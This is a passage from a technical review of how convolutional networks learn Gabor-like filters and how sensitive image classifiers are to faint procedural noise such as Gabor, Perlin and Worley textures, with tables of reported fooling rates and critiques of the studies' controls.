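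They then skipped the random-label training and drew the filters from a distribution based on the images' statistics. The table shows how accurately a network with three convolutional layers classified new CIFAR-10 images.

| Layers drawn in this way | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

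A suitable profile therefore helps the network early in training, but most of the advantage disappears as training continues. The experiment used small filters, so it doesn't show whether carefully shaped large filters would help more.

Measures that examine filters one at a time can detect what the energy profile misses. Excess kurtosis, which Ricci and colleagues tracked, can do this because it changes when the filters are mixed. It rose during training, which is evidence that the filters acquire particular shapes as well as a particular balance of frequencies. Recognition may not depend on those shapes, though, since the network Leutenegger trained by backpropagation classified CIFAR-10 fairly well without striped filters.

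The linear model leaves out two things that can single out one set of filters among all its rotations. The first is the non-linear step, which acts on each filter's output separately, so mixing the filters no longer gives an equivalent set. The second is non-Gaussian structure such as edges, which independent component analysis also relies on.

### Filters and gradients

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, relate the filters to what the network responds to after training. For each patch of each image, they calculate the gradient of the network's output, a list that says how much the output would change if each pixel value changed slightly. They multiply every pair of numbers in this list, which gives a square table called an outer product, and average the tables over all patches. Their hypothesis is that the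 result is proportional to the covariance of the filters:

WᵀW ∝ Σ g gᵀ

Here W is a table with one filter per row, g is the gradient for one patch, and the sum runs over all patches and images.

Suppose a network's output depends only on p − q, the difference between two pixels. Its gradient is then proportional to (1, −1), and the gradient's outer product with itself is proportional to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. A filter with weights 1 and −1 produces the same matrix, up to scale. The filters emphasise the combinations of pixels that most affect the output.

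Beaglehole and colleagues checked the relation in AlexNet and all the standard VGGs and ResNets trained on ImageNet. The correlation between the two tables was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13. It was lower before training, and slightly lower for larger filters.

Some of this agreement follows from the network's structure. A change to a patch can affect the output only through the layer's filters, so every gradient is a weighted sum of those filters. If the later layers used all the filters equally and independently, the two tables would match exactly, even with random weights. The relation is best read as a condition that trained networks approximately satisfy, and it doesn't by itself explain why the output should depend on edges.

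The supporting theorem covers a single step of gradient descent from a first layer whose weights are all zero. After that step, every filter is a multiple of the same pattern, an average of the training patches weighted by their labels. The linear model has the same limitation, since all its filters also move together.

A stronger test used kernel machines, which predict an image's label from its similarity to the training images and have no filters. The procedure repeats three steps:

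1. Fit the kernel machine to the labelled images.
2. Average the outer products of its gradients over all patches.
3. Use the resulting table to reweight the pixels in each patch when measuring similarity, then fit again.

On photographs of house numbers, the main patterns in the learned table looked like edge detectors, and they also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, many resembled Gabor functions of different orientations. But these patterns are eigenvectors of the table, and eigenvectors of image statistics often look like gratings. In a 7 by 7 window, a coarse grating is hard to distinguish from a Gabor function. The table is also ambiguous in the same way as the energy profile, because WᵀW stays the same when a rotation mixes the filters.

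The experiment also suggests how much learned filters help. The table shows the percentage of new images that each method classified correctly.

| Images | Kernel machine, no learned patterns | One learned layer | Several learned layers | Small convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 81.4 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 86.0 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
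| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 29.8 |

Learned patterns helped with house numbers, where the method has to find strokes against a varied background, but made almost no difference to the two sets of everyday objects.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that edge detectors probably emerge from the nature of the task rather than from a particular architecture. Their kernel results support the claim that no particular architecture is needed, although the kernels they used still compare images patch by patch. If "task" means recognising objects, the claim that the task produces edge detectors conflicts with the random-label results of Chowers and Weiss. The reported kernel machines learned from true labels, so their results can't separate the influence of the labels from that of the images. Running the same procedure with random labels would test this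 directly.

In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved a version of the gradient relation for fully connected linear networks with L layers, in which the filter covariance equals the average outer product raised to the power 1/L. The proof requires either carefully balanced starting weights or weight decay, a constant pull on all weights towards zero. In one five-layer example, the similarity between the two quantities was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000, which again suggests that much of the agreement doesn't come from learning.

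They also give a simple network for which the relation fails. It has two inputs, replaces each negative one with zero and adds the results. Its filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their covariance matrix has zeros off the diagonal. But both inputs are positive in a quarter of cases, and both then affect the output, so the average outer product has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it. No power of the average outer product is proportional to the covariance matrix, even though the network computes its target function perfectly.

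Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the hypothesis with an identity that must hold when training with weight decay has settled. At that point, the pull towards zero exactly balances the error signal, which gives

WᵀW = −(1/nγ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

where n is the number of training examples, γ is the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. In fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this matched the learned weights more closely than the gradient relation in most cases. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed settings in which the older relation is almost uncorrelated with the true weights.

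The same balance implies that each filter is a weighted sum of the inputs it received, where the weights are the error signals that remain at its output. In the first layer, those inputs are training patches. The error signals affect which patches dominate the sum, but the identity does not determine those signals.

### When do filters become localised?

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) extends the whitening account to networks that learn without labels. In contrastive learning, a network receives altered versions of each image, such as cropped or blurred ones, and learns to give similar outputs for versions of the same image and different outputs for different images.

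Their network has one layer of filters, a non-linear step that squares each response, an average over all positions and a final linear layer. Because of the squaring, the average keeps information about stripes that the purely linear network loses. They proved that, for simple alterations, the best filters are gratings and the best final layer whitens some frequencies and ignores the rest. The result holds approximately for any collection of images whose statistics are the same at every position.

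Sensitivity is again highest at intermediate frequencies, here as a compromise between whitening, which favours frequencies with low power, and resistance to noise, which favours those with high power. This peak remains even at the optimum, whereas the peak in the formula for linear networks comes from stopping the training early.

In experiments with 256 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and artificial noise all learned gratings. On colour images, each grating used only one of three colour channels, which were roughly grey, red-green and blue-yellow. These channels match the colour directions that pairwise correlations produce. However, the gratings filled the whole filter window and were not Gabor-like.

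Torralba and Weiss obtained much more localised filters when they switched to the stronger image alterations used in leading systems, which combine mirroring, crops of varying size and proportions, and non-linear colour changes. They suggest that localised filters respond more consistently under these changes. Varying the crop size could be responsible, since resizing an image changes the frequency of its stripes. For example, enlarging an image by half lowers a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel to 0.17. A Gabor function with σ = 2 pixels covers a frequency range about as wide as that shift, so it would still respond, whereas a wide grating would not. Objects in photographs also vary in size. A classifier trained on true labels has to tolerate this variation, but one trained on random labels does not, so large filters trained on the two kinds of label might differ in shape even if their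 energy profiles agree.

The contrastive networks also provide some evidence about whether the filters' shapes are useful for classification. Torralba and Weiss measured how well the learned outputs classified CIFAR-10 images. For most alterations, networks that replaced negative responses with zero did about as well as partial whitening of the images' principal components, which involves no learned filters. Only the localised filters captured something useful beyond whitening.

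## How sensitive are networks to Gabor-like patterns?

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, hypothesised that networks are sensitive to Gabor noise, a texture from computer graphics, because it "exploits specific features learned by the convolutional filters". They pointed out that universal perturbations look somewhat like Gabor noise, and that trained networks have filters resembling Gabor functions and colour blobs.

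This combines a claim about behaviour with a claim about its cause. Co and colleagues measured the behaviour by counting how often Gabor noise changes the label a network assigns. They did not examine or alter any filters.

### What is Gabor noise?

To make Gabor noise, one scatters points at random over an image, places a copy of a Gabor function g on each point and adds up the copies:

G(x, y) = Σ wᵢ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

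Here (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of point i and wᵢ is its weight. The copies could differ in orientation, frequency and width, but Co and colleagues gave all the copies in a pattern the same settings and weight.

The overlapping copies of the Gabor function merge into slightly irregular stripes that cover the whole image, much like an imperfect grating. This happens because adding waves of the same frequency and orientation gives another wave of that frequency and orientation. The copies reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, so Co and colleagues also evened out the contrast.

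### The main experiment

Co and colleagues tested three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They generated 1,000 patterns with random orientations, frequencies and window widths, and added each one to the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which the networks had not seen in training. No pattern changed any colour value by more than 12, about 5% of the range. As a baseline, they used 1,000 patterns of pixel noise, which adds either 12 or −12 to each colour value, chosen independently at random. The table shows the fooling rates.

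| Network | Gabor noise, median | Gabor noise, middle half of patterns | Pixel noise, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 49.3% to 61.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 44.3% to 50.1% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 32.8% to 36.9% | 13.2% |

A typical Gabor pattern changed 2.6 times as many labels as pixel noise in VGG-19 and Inception v3, and 1.8 times as many in ResNet-50. The results for pixel noise hardly varied between patterns, as expected, since each pattern consists of more than 150,000 independent random values and any two are statistically almost identical.

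The ranking of the networks depends on the type of noise. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to pixel noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so a single measure of robustness would not describe sensitivity to both types.

Co and colleagues also measured how much the networks' output probabilities changed. For each image, they took the largest change in any label's probability, then averaged over the images. For VGG-19, the median was 39.1 percentage points with Gabor noise and 13.9 with pixel noise. Gabor noise therefore has a large effect on the output, beyond just changing which of two almost equally likely labels ranks higher.

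The strongest of the 1,000 patterns changed 71.4% of VGG-19's labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the network's weights and 10,000 images to compute a universal perturbation that changed 77.8%, with a slightly stricter bound of 10. A simple texture with random settings came fairly close without using the weights or the images.

### Do the same patterns work on every network?

Co and colleagues took the ten patterns with the greatest effect on VGG-19 and checked their fooling rates on the other two networks.

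| Network | Ten strongest patterns for VGG-19 | Median of all 1,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 69.7% to 71.4% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.7% to 53.4% | 46.8% |
| Inception v3 | 37.9% to 39.4% | 34.9% |

These patterns were in the top quarter for all three networks, so their strength transfers. But their advantage over a typical pattern shrank from at least 14 percentage points on VGG-19 to between 3 and 7 on the others. The networks mostly share a sensitivity to Gabor noise in general, and to a lesser extent a sensitivity to the same particular patterns.

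The frequency of label changes varied much more between images than between patterns. For each image, Co and colleagues calculated the share of the 1,000 Gabor patterns that changed its label. This share was near zero for many images and near 100% for many others, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between.

| Network | A quarter of images: at most | Median image | A quarter of images: at least |
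|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 18.4% | 60.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 45.1% | 84.6% |
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 19.8% | 65.6% |

The median image never changed its label under pixel noise in any of the networks, so a 50% fooling rate doesn't mean that each image has an even chance of changing its label.

Some images may be more sensitive because the network was already unsure about them, in which case many kinds of disturbance would change their labels. Or they may contain smooth areas where faint stripes stand out. Comparing each image's sensitivity with the network's original confidence and with the image's texture would help distinguish these explanations, but Co and colleagues report neither comparison.

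### What the baseline can't separate

The experiment shows that Gabor noise disturbs these networks more than pixel noise of the same maximum size. The resemblance to Gabor functions may not be the cause, since the two textures also differ in several other ways.

Pixel noise has equal power at all frequencies and orientations, so much of it is very fine detail. Chowers and Weiss found that trained first layers respond weakly to the finest patterns, at least in networks with small filters. A texture could therefore disrupt a network more than pixel noise does just because it is smoother. The experiment lacks two useful controls. Soft blotches with the same contrast and a similar scale would show whether stripes matter, and a plain grating would show whether the irregularities of Gabor noise add anything to the effect of its frequency and orientation.

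Gabor noise and pixel noise also differ in colour. The formula for Gabor noise gives one number per pixel, so the pattern is presumably colourless, changing red, green and blue by the same amount. Pixel noise changes each channel independently. If a filter adds the three channels with equal weights, a colourless pattern at full strength changes the sum at a single pixel by 36, whereas independent changes of 12 or −12 in each channel change it by a root mean square of about 21. Some of the advantage of Gabor noise could therefore come from changing all the channels together.

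If the noise was colourless, the experiment also did not test the colour-blob half of the hypothesis, because the red-against-blue filter from the earlier example gives exactly 0 on any colourless pattern. Testing it would require comparing faint patches of opposing colours with grey patches of the same size and strength.

The first-layer filters in VGG-19 and Inception v3 are only 3 by 3 pixels. Only ResNet-50's, at 7 by 7 pixels, are large enough to closely resemble the usual pictures of Gabor-like filters, and ResNet-50 showed the smallest increase over pixel noise. Three networks that differ in many ways can't establish a trend, but the result gives no sign that larger striped filters make a network more sensitive.

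### The problem with the frequency parameter

The paper by Co and colleagues is unclear about which stripe widths disturb the networks most. For vertical stripes, the wave in its formula is cos(2πλx), which makes λ a frequency. Co and colleagues drew λ from the range 1.5 to 9. If these values were cycles per pixel, they would all exceed 0.5, the highest frequency that a pixel grid can represent. At λ = 3, for example, the wave would equal 1 at every pixel, so there would be no stripes.

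The values of λ make more sense as wavelengths, measured in pixels from one stripe to the next. The formula in the group's larger study divides by λ instead of multiplying by it, and the 2019 paper links λ to the thickness of the bands. If so, the stripes repeated every 1.5 to 9 pixels, a range that includes the scale of many first-layer filters.

Neither reading fits the paper's remark that patterns with λ below 0.3 had less effect than average, because the range excludes such values. The remark may refer to a different scale or an earlier version of the experiment. As written, it can't support the paper's suggestion that Gabor noise stops working below some value of λ.

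The orientation of the stripes and the width of the window made little difference to the fooling rate. No single stripe width seems to have been essential within the range tested. The fooling rate correlated weakly with λ, which sets the stripe width, for Inception v3 and apparently not at all for ResNet-50. Among five strong patterns that the paper illustrates, λ ranges from 2.93 to 8.45.

### Perlin noise

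Co, de Maupeou and colleagues compared Gabor noise with a texture that isn't made of Gabor functions. This larger study, *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, was released as a preprint in 2018 and appeared at a computer security conference in 2019. "Procedural noise" means textures that a computer generates from a short formula.

Perlin noise, a common type in film graphics, starts with a grid laid over the image. Each grid point receives a random direction in which brightness increases, and each pixel blends the values from the four grid points around it. The result is a smooth, cloudy texture, to which one can add finer copies of the same kind. Co and colleagues then passed the cloudy values p through a sine function:

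C(p) = sin(2πφp)

As p rises smoothly across the image, C(p) oscillates between −1 and 1. This turns the clouds into curved light and dark bands, like contour lines on a map. A larger φ makes the bands thinner.

The two studies differ in several respects, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| | Gabor noise paper | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel value | 12 | 16 |
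| Networks | 3 | 5 |
| Range of λ | 1.5 to 9 | Up to the side length of the image |
| Orientations in one Gabor pattern | 1 | 1 to 12 |
| What the rate counts | Changed labels | Wrong labels |
| Comparison textures | Pixel noise | Pixel noise and Perlin noise |

The next table shows the percentage of wrong labels after Co and colleagues added 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 patterns of pixel noise to photographs. These percentages include photographs that a network misclassifies even without noise, which for Inception v3 was 22.3% of them.

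| Inception v3 | Pixel noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Median pattern | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Strongest pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The median Perlin pattern raised the error rate by 35.4 percentage points over the rate without noise, the median Gabor pattern by 26.8 and pixel noise by 4.7. Perlin noise was also somewhat stronger on the other networks. A texture can therefore disturb a network without being built from Gabor functions. Using Gabor functions also does not guarantee a strong effect, since the weakest Gabor pattern caused fewer errors than any of the pixel noise.

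Co and colleagues suggest that Gabor and Perlin noise both exploit simple features that networks learn in their early layers, and that Perlin noise is stronger because it is a more complex mixture of them. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If Gabor noise had been stronger, its closer match with the filters would have seemed an equally good explanation. To be useful, the hypothesis would have to predict how strong new textures will be, relative to each other, from a network's filters.

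Perlin noise is also not a stripe-free control, because in a small window its curved bands look like the parallel stripes that Gabor-like filters respond to. The comparison shows that the stripes needn't have one orientation and spacing across the whole image. The results within Gabor noise also suggest that a single orientation isn't needed, since the number of orientations in a pattern had little correlation with its effect. The comparison leaves open whether a texture without stripes would work as well.

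### Coarse or fine patterns?

Stripe width mattered more in the larger study. The correlation between stripe width (λ) and the error rate was at least 0.52 for every network, so Gabor patterns with wider stripes tended to cause more errors. For Perlin noise, patterns with thinner bands tended to cause more errors in the four networks without special training against adversarial perturbations. Co and colleagues use "frequency" to mean how often edges follow one another, which differs slightly from spatial frequency. A linear correlation can also miss a peak at intermediate widths, so the study doesn't show which spatial frequency causes the most errors.

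The two studies may have tested mostly different Gabor patterns. In the smaller study, λ was at most 9. If Co and colleagues drew λ evenly from its whole range in the larger study, about 97% of their values for Inception v3, whose input is 299 pixels wide, were above 9.

Such coarse patterns match first-layer filters poorly. The vertical-edge filter's factor falls from 8 for stripes that repeat every 4 pixels to 0.5 for stripes that repeat every 100. If smooth stripes that wide were among the strongest patterns, a match with small first-layer filters would be unlikely to explain their strength. However, the steps that even out the contrast and limit the pixel changes may have given the coarse patterns sharper edges, which a filter can respond to strongly. Measuring the spatial frequencies in the finished patterns would show whether this happened.

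### Which images and labels are affected?

Gabor and Perlin noise disturbed much the same photographs. Within each network, an image's sensitivity to one correlated with its sensitivity to the other at 0.89 to 0.92. The two textures may act on the same weakness, or some photographs may be easy to disturb. Sensitivity correlated less strongly between different networks, at 0.56 to 0.81 for comparisons involving VGG-19 or ResNet-50.

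VGG-19 misclassified 97.7% of the photographs under at least one of the 1,000 Gabor patterns, compared with 98.3% for Perlin noise. Both figures include the 29.4% of photographs that it misclassified without noise.

Most of the errors don't come from the network recognising the pattern as one particular object, since for about 90% of Gabor patterns the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of the images. Some patterns did lead a network to mistake a striped texture for a striped object. The strongest Gabor pattern for Inception v3 often produced the label "window screen", which accounted for 37.8% of the wrongly labelled images. Perlin noise frequently led to "brain coral", and also to "maze" and "shower curtain". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their computed patterns, unlike most Gabor patterns, pushed images towards a few dominant labels.

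These patterns also disrupt object detection. Co and colleagues tested YOLO v3, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, on 1,000 photographs. They measured average precision, which combines how many of the objects a network finds with how many of its detections are correct. A perfect score is 1. The network scored about 0.34 with pixel noise but only 0.09 with one Gabor pattern. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its score. Its errors on people, the most common category in the photographs, were mostly missed detections rather than false ones.

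### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tested two more textures. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a triangular grid and has no visible preferred direction. Worley noise sets each pixel's brightness according to its distance from the nearest of a set of random points, which produces a pattern of cells. With 50 points in a 299 by 299 image, the cells are about 40 pixels across and contain no regular stripes. The published procedure also colours the points red.

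The table shows the accuracy of two undefended networks, with a bound of about 12. The ranges cover different versions of the same texture.

| Noise | Inception v3 on ImageNet | ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Black and white specks | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Gabor | 57.9% | 76.2% |
| Perlin | 53.4% | 63.3% |
| Simplex | 72.7% to 73.3% | 47.9% to 50.5% |
| Worley | 32.3% to 32.9% | 51.6% to 56.0% |

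Worley noise did the most damage on ImageNet and Simplex noise did the most on CIFAR-10. Gabor noise was weaker than Perlin noise on both datasets. These results make it harder to argue that Gabor noise has a special effect because it matches the filters. They also suggest that textures without regular stripes can be very disruptive, although the edges between Worley cells and the red points could still activate edge filters.

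The rankings may not be reliable. Yan and colleagues tested only one setting for Gabor noise (λ = 8) and one period and band frequency for Perlin noise, and other settings could change the order. They claim that both new textures outperform earlier procedural noise, but in this table Simplex noise is weaker than Gabor and Perlin noise on ImageNet. In another of their tests, Simplex noise caused Inception v3 to mislabel 49% to 51% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 27% here, and they don't explain the difference.

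### Newer and larger networks

All of these experiments used network designs from 2014 to 2018. A limited search found no reported fooling rates for faint Gabor or Perlin noise on current convolutional networks, vision transformers or image-language models.

Making convolutional networks larger did not help much in a related test. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adjusted Gabor noise for each photograph to push the network towards a chosen wrong label. They combined the accuracy at six noise strengths into one score, where 100 means as accurate as networks trained against this noise. ResNet-18 scored 4.2, ResNet-50 scored 4.9 and the much larger ResNeXt-101 scored 5.3. Training ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images raised its score only to 8.0.

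Kang and colleagues also remark that random versions of their noise have minimal effect on classifiers. This need not contradict the high fooling rates for random Gabor patterns, because the remark comes from a comparison of attacks that aim for a specific wrong label, and a pattern can change many labels without producing the one an attacker wants. They give no fooling rates for the random versions.

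Tests with ordinary image distortions do include newer designs. *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* (2024) reports results for ConvNeXt on two sets of distortions. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) compares a vision transformer with a version of ResNet-50 that is about equally accurate on clean photographs, at just over 81%. On photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, including blur, snow and random noise, the transformer's accuracy was 58.9% and ResNet-50's was 52.0%. Higher accuracy on this mixture doesn't show that the transformer would also resist faint stripes. Testing it with Gabor noise would be particularly informative because it divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes its first-layer filters large enough to hold several stripes.

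## Why would a pattern that matches the filters disturb the network?

A filter multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results, so even a faint pattern can change the filter's response a lot if most of the pattern's products with the weights have the same sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses this to explain why small perturbations can change a network's output.

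### Matching one filter

Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than ε. The response changes most if every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

matched pattern: ε · Σ |wᵢ|

If the signs of the changes are random, the products partly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is

random signs: ε · √(Σ wᵢ²)

For the vertical-edge filter from the earlier examples and a bound of 10, the matched pattern produces a response of 80 and a pattern of random signs produces about 35, a ratio of 2.3. For a filter with n weights, the ratio is at most √n, and it equals √n when all the weights have the same size. An 11 by 11 filter in three colours has 363 weights, so its limit is about 19.

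Most filters fall short of the limit. For a black-and-white Gabor filter of this size, with σ = 2 pixels and stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the ratio is about 11, because many weights near the border are close to zero. For a filter with random Gaussian weights, it is about 15. At a single position, a matched pattern therefore has a larger advantage over random noise when the filter is random than when it is a Gabor filter.

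The effect doesn't need a convolutional layer. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier with one weight per pixel to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then shifted every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that pushed the digit towards the wrong label. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The limit √n also grows with the size of the input, and is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

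### Matching at many positions

A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position, and a pattern that matches the filter at one position may not match it one pixel along. Stripes solve much of this problem because they repeat. For example, vertical stripes that are two pixels light and two pixels dark make the vertical-edge filter respond with 80 or −80 at every position, the largest magnitude the bound allows.

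That filter is an unusually easy case because its middle column is zero. A larger striped filter responds strongly where the pattern's light stripes fall on its positive weights. It hardly responds a quarter of a cycle further along, and after half a cycle it responds strongly again with the opposite sign. The pattern therefore matches the filter only at some positions, but these recur across the whole image.

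Gabor-like filters respond more strongly to a matching grating than filters with random weights do, because their sensitivity is concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies instead of spread over many. A grating with the same frequency and orientation as the Gabor filter above produces up to 79% of the maximum response. Over all positions, the filter's root-mean-square response to this grating is about six times its response to random signs. For a filter with random weights, even the best colourless grating usually produces less than twice the response to random signs.

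The pattern's colours also have to match the filter's. The table compares the vertical-edge filter on a grey image with the earlier red-against-blue filter, again with a bound of 10.

| Pattern | Vertical-edge filter | Red-against-blue filter |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the filter | 80 | 320 |
| Random signs, typical size | 35 | 85 |
| Best colourless pattern | 80 | 0 |

The opposite colours in learned colour-blob filters do not cancel perfectly, so a colourless pattern would produce a small response instead of none. Colourless stripes could still disturb a network through its black-and-white filters, but this would hardly involve the colour blobs.

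### From a response to a label

A large response in the first layer doesn't necessarily change the label. The vertical-edge filter gives 600 on an edge with a contrast of 150, so an extra 80 from the stripes makes little difference there. In a smooth area such as a clear sky, the filter would normally give almost no response, but the stripes raise it to about 80 over the whole area.

Later layers can also cancel the disturbance. If a later unit subtracts one filter's output from another's and the pattern raises both by 40, the unit's output stays the same. Training could favour such cancellation, since a useful network must tolerate changes in lighting and contrast.

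Whether the label changes also depends on how decisive the original prediction was. For a linear classifier, the smallest change per pixel that can flip the label is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This follows from a construction in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024).

### Patterns that disturb a whole layer

A layer has many filters, and no single pattern can match all of them. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, developed a method for finding the pattern that disturbs a layer most. It relies on a linear approximation:

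f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x) v

Here f(x) is the layer's output for image x, and v is the added pattern. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how much each output changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Khrulkov and Oseledets searched within the bound for the v that makes J(x)v as large as possible over 64 images. They raised each output change to the tenth power before adding them up, so the largest changes count far more than the rest.

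The solution is called a singular vector of the Jacobian, in a generalised sense, and the size of the response is the singular value. The method finds it by repetition:

1. Start with a pattern and calculate how it changes the layer's outputs.
2. Work backwards from those changes, with the largest weighted most, to find the direction in which each pixel value should move.
3. Move every pixel value to the bound in that direction, and repeat.

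With a single filter at a single position, this gives the signs of the weights, as in the matched pattern above.

They tested the patterns on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a bound of 10.

| Network | Layer used | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| VGG-19 | Next convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| VGG-19 | Convolution after that | 1,601 | 50% |
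| ResNet-50 | First convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet-50 | A layer near the end | 139 | 34% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest singular value in the table gave the highest fooling rate. The comparison is imperfect because layer outputs have different scales, but it supports the point that the size of a response poorly predicts its effect on the label. Khrulkov and Oseledets also report that layers closer to the input tended to give better perturbations.

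The patterns for early layers look like edges and stripes. Co and colleagues note that those for first layers resemble Gabor noise, but they compared the pictures only by eye.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all. In line with this, the VGG-19 pattern changed 60% of VGG-16's labels and 47% of ResNet-50's, more than the patterns computed for those networks did. But the VGG-19 pattern came from a layer that follows four convolutions, where each output depends on a 16-by-16-pixel window. The pattern therefore reflects combinations of filters as well as the first layer's individual filters. The stripes could also have a more general cause, since convolution treats gratings differently from other patterns whatever the weights are.

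### Why linear convolutions are most sensitive to gratings

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, worked out which input patterns disturb a stack of convolutional layers the most. Their answer is single gratings, if three assumptions hold:

- The edges of the image wrap around, so a filter that extends past the right border continues at the left.
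- The network has no non-linear steps.
- Each filter moves by one pixel at a time (a stride of one).

The reason is easiest to see for one filter and a grey image. Convolution multiplies each grating in the input by its own factor. Apart from a constant, the total power of the output is therefore

Σ |H(f)|² · |V(f)|²

where V(f) is the amount of grating f in the pattern and H(f) is the filter's factor for it. If the pattern has a fixed total power, the best choice is to put all of it into the grating with the largest factor. For the vertical-edge filter, this is the vertical grating that repeats every 4 pixels, with a factor of 8.

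A second layer applies the factors again, so two vertical-edge filters in a row multiply this grating by 64 and the one that repeats every 16 pixels by about 9. The preferred frequency's advantage grows from 2.6 times to 6.8 times. With several channels, each frequency has a small table of factors instead of one. The most disruptive pattern is still a single grating, but with its own strength and phase in each colour. Tsuzuku and Sato show that connections that skip layers, and the usual normalisation layers, don't change this result.

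When a layer has a stride greater than 1, the most disruptive pattern can be a mixture of gratings. A stride of 2 keeps only every second position in each direction, and some gratings, such as stripes at 0.125 and 0.375 cycles per pixel, become indistinguishable at those positions. The mixture can contain up to 4 such gratings for a stride of 2 and up to 16 for AlexNet's stride of 4. This number grows as strides accumulate across layers. ResNet-50 reduces the width of the image by a factor of 32 overall, so the same reasoning allows a mixture of up to 1,024 gratings. The result is therefore more specific about early layers than about a whole network.

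The wrap-around assumption is also unrealistic. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) notes that image-recognition networks normally surround the image with zeros instead. The decomposition into gratings then no longer holds exactly, according to *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). In a single layer of 3 by 3 filters, the zeros affect only the outermost ring of pixels, which is less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image, but the affected area grows with each layer.

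Linearity is the most doubtful assumption, because it requires the network's output to change at a constant slope. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing the output between an image and its perturbed version, and found that the slope changed more often in the adversarial direction than in random directions. The output could still follow a linear trend overall if these changes were small, but the theorem can't prove that real networks are sensitive to gratings.

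The theorem limits the pattern's total power, while most experiments limit the largest change to any pixel. Under the per-pixel limit, hard-edged stripes can be stronger than a smooth grating because they change every pixel by the full amount.

### Testing single gratings

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction on ordinary networks. They added one grating at a time to a batch of images, with the same stripes in every colour channel, and recorded the fooling rate for each frequency and orientation. The test requires only the network's predicted labels, not its weights.

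For ImageNet, they chose the grating with the highest average fooling rate across four networks and used it on all four. The bound was 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The last column shows the best available pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed, usually for a different network.

| Network | Random noise | One grating | Computed universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 45.5% |
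| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% |

The same grating changed at least four times as many labels as random noise in GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and almost four times as many in DenseNet. With a bound of 20, it changed between 62.3% and 76.3% of labels. Replacing the smooth waves with hard-edged stripes raised GoogLeNet's rate to 44.1% at the original bound but made less difference to the other networks.

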